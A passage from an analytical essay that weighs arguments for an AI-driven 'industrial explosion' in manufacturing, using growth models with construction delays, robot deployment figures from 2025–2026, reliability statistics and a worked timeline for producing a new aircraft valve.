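| Production experience | None | High if the firm's crew stays | None except what new staff bring |
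| Related industry | None | Existing suppliers, repairers and customers | Depends on the site, with every relationship still to build |
| Institutions | None of its own; a company has to hold the permits and contracts | Finance and approvals already in place, but old rules and habits too | Possibly plenty of capital, with approvals still to get |

The new enterprise scores worse on everything except the freedom to start afresh, but much of the difference disappears if it can hire the crew of a plant that has just closed.

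### The argument for an industrial explosion

These scores assume that people still do most of the physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) considers what could happen if AI first directs those people and then replaces them.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do, and physical output could rise tenfold within a few years. If that took five years, output would grow by 58 per cent a year. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They argue that, with existing physical technology and all mental work automated, this stock of machines could double about once a year. The third stage is manufacturing with atomic precision. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output that doubles every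 week and the limits that natural resources would set.

The first stage is the closest to what researchers have tested. Customer-support workers with an AI assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, but novices in a laboratory got no clear benefit from AI. Those trials used much weaker models than the argument assumes, so they don't refute it, but a tenfold rise would need a far larger effect. Differences between workers can be that large, as they were in the cotton mills of 1910, but British managers in Bombay could not close the gap with New England by giving instructions.

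Some readers thought the estimate was too low. In comments on *The industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong, one reader passed on David Manheim's objection that the estimate relied too heavily on the assumption that worker quality follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average, bringing everyone closer to their level would add much more than estimated.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast output could grow in the second stage. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry holds. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them.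 If factories could make their own workers, owners could put nearly all output into more factories. Binder calculates that output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. If owners reinvested only half of output, it would double every 20 months.

He expects a slower start, because the present economy makes few robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

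Binder also estimates that a $30,000 robot working round the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, not counting installation. The Industrial Brain puts the cost of partly automating one production line at about $200,000, which the same saving would cover in 40 weeks. So if the robot can do the job, cost is not much of an obstacle.

### Skill, bottlenecks and building time

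It is harder to say whether an AI can do the job. Binder assumes an AI that can do the mental work people do, and says that current systems are not close to this. The assumption removes much of the problem of tacit knowledge, but not all of it. Even an experienced engineer who moves to a new steelworks needs time to learn how that plant behaves.

The tables also describe established American industries, whose crews already know their plants. A robot factory that made as much scrap as Tangshan did would use more ore and electricity per usable tonne than the tables imply, and would have less left over to build the next factory.

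Binder argues that if one task in 20 resists automation, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of labour. The arithmetic is right if workers are interchangeable. But if the remaining task is judging a furnace by eye, and only a thousand people can do it, output depends on how fast they can train others.

He argues that slow adoption could delay the expansion by only a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether such an AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts that the expansion will ever happen. But a firm or country trying to catch up may mostly want to know how long that delay will be.

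Even machines that work well take time to spread. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked fine but were still not everywhere six years later, though the company had grown much bigger. This was probably because the robots needed reliability engineering, maintenance staff and better profit margins. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the same contributor expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless. Both companies depended on human engineers, so a defender of the fast view could say that AI would have solved their problems sooner.

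A simple formula shows how much building time matters. Suppose the owners reinvest all output, and each unit of working plant produces p units of new plant a year, which start work only after a delay of T years. The growth rate g is then given by

g = p·e^(−gT)

The exponential term appears because a plant that opens today was paid for out of the smaller economy of T years ago. With no delay, output doubles every year if p is 0.69.

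| Delay before new plant works | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 4 years | 2.7 years |

Output can grow very fast by historical standards even with a delay in getting factories running. Poor yield slows growth further, and with a two-year delay and half the usable output, the doubling time rises to 3.1 years. Even if machines produced new plant a hundred times as fast, a two-year delay would keep the doubling time above four months. Anyone who expects output to double weekly has to explain how factories could be built and running within weeks.

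### Robots in 2026

Robot sales were growing in 2025 and 2026, but sales figures don't show how much work the robots do. The Industrial Brain, which draws mainly on figures from companies and investors, reports that the Chinese firm Unitree delivered more than 5,500 units in 2025 and that AGIBOT shipped more than 5,100 humanoid robots. Most went to research laboratories and controlled logistics sites, not to machine shops or assembly lines.

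The newsletter's closest example to production is at Foxconn's plant in Houston. In March 2026 Skild AI, which makes general-purpose software for robots, deployed it there on lines that assemble Nvidia hardware. The newsletter calls this the first real-world test of such software at industrial scale. It doesn't report yield, running hours or how often people had to step in, and without those figures nobody can tell whether this was sustained output or a long demonstration.

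The two differ most in reliability. By the newsletter's rough estimate, robots in demonstrations succeed about 95 per cent of the time, while factories typically need more than 99.9 per cent. If a product goes through 20 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of products come out without a fault. That rises to 98 per cent if each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time.

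Automated lines can also be slow to change. Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI, told CNBC that a person can retrain in a day after a design change, while changing the automation takes three to six months (quoted in The News International, *Ex-OpenAI executive Bob McGrew launches Arda to accelerate US manufacturing*). McGrew's company, Arda, sells software for this problem, so he has an interest in stressing it. By his figures, a factory that changed its product four times a year would spend the whole year adjusting its automation. A latecomer that is still learning what to make may therefore do better with people at first.

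Design tools have impressive demonstrations too. An engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked Prometheus's system in one sentence to design such a craft again. According to 宇航猿, the system compared several types and chose one very like the original. But the original is famous, so its design could have been in the training data. It would be much better evidence if the system designed a new valve and a factory then made it for a year at normal yield. Blue Origin, Bezos's space company, is testing the tools on two projects.

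### A timeline for one new product

Suppose a company wants to make a new aircraft valve, either in a plant it builds or in one it has bought and will refit. AI cuts the design work from eight months to one, including the time engineers need to check the result, and makes diagnosing faults six times as fast. It does not speed up construction, the trial runs themselves or the endurance tests that customers require. Each stage starts only when the previous one is finished. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the comparison simple.

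| Stage (months) | New plant, no AI | New plant, with AI | Bought plant, no AI | Bought plant, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the valve | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Building or refitting | 24 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Trial runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Diagnosing faults | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Testing finished valves | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **60** | **48** | **31** | **21.5** |

AI saves a fifth of the time at the new plant, where construction takes up half of the remaining time. At the bought plant, AI saves almost a third, and testing takes up nearly half of the remaining time. Without AI, buying a plant instead of building one saves 29 months, far more than the 12 months AI saves at a new plant.

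AI saves less time if the stages can overlap. If the company can put up the building while engineers are still designing the valve, design no longer delays the plant. The new plant then takes 52 months without AI and 47 with it, a saving of five months. On the other hand, if AI also chooses better trials and halves the number needed, the 48 months in the table fall to 42.

Bezos wants to make the cycle from idea to product at least ten times faster. He told Axios that getting 10 per cent more thrust from an existing jet engine can take ten years. At the new valve plant, a tenfold improvement would cut the time to six months. Even if design and diagnosis took no time, the other stages would still take 46 months.
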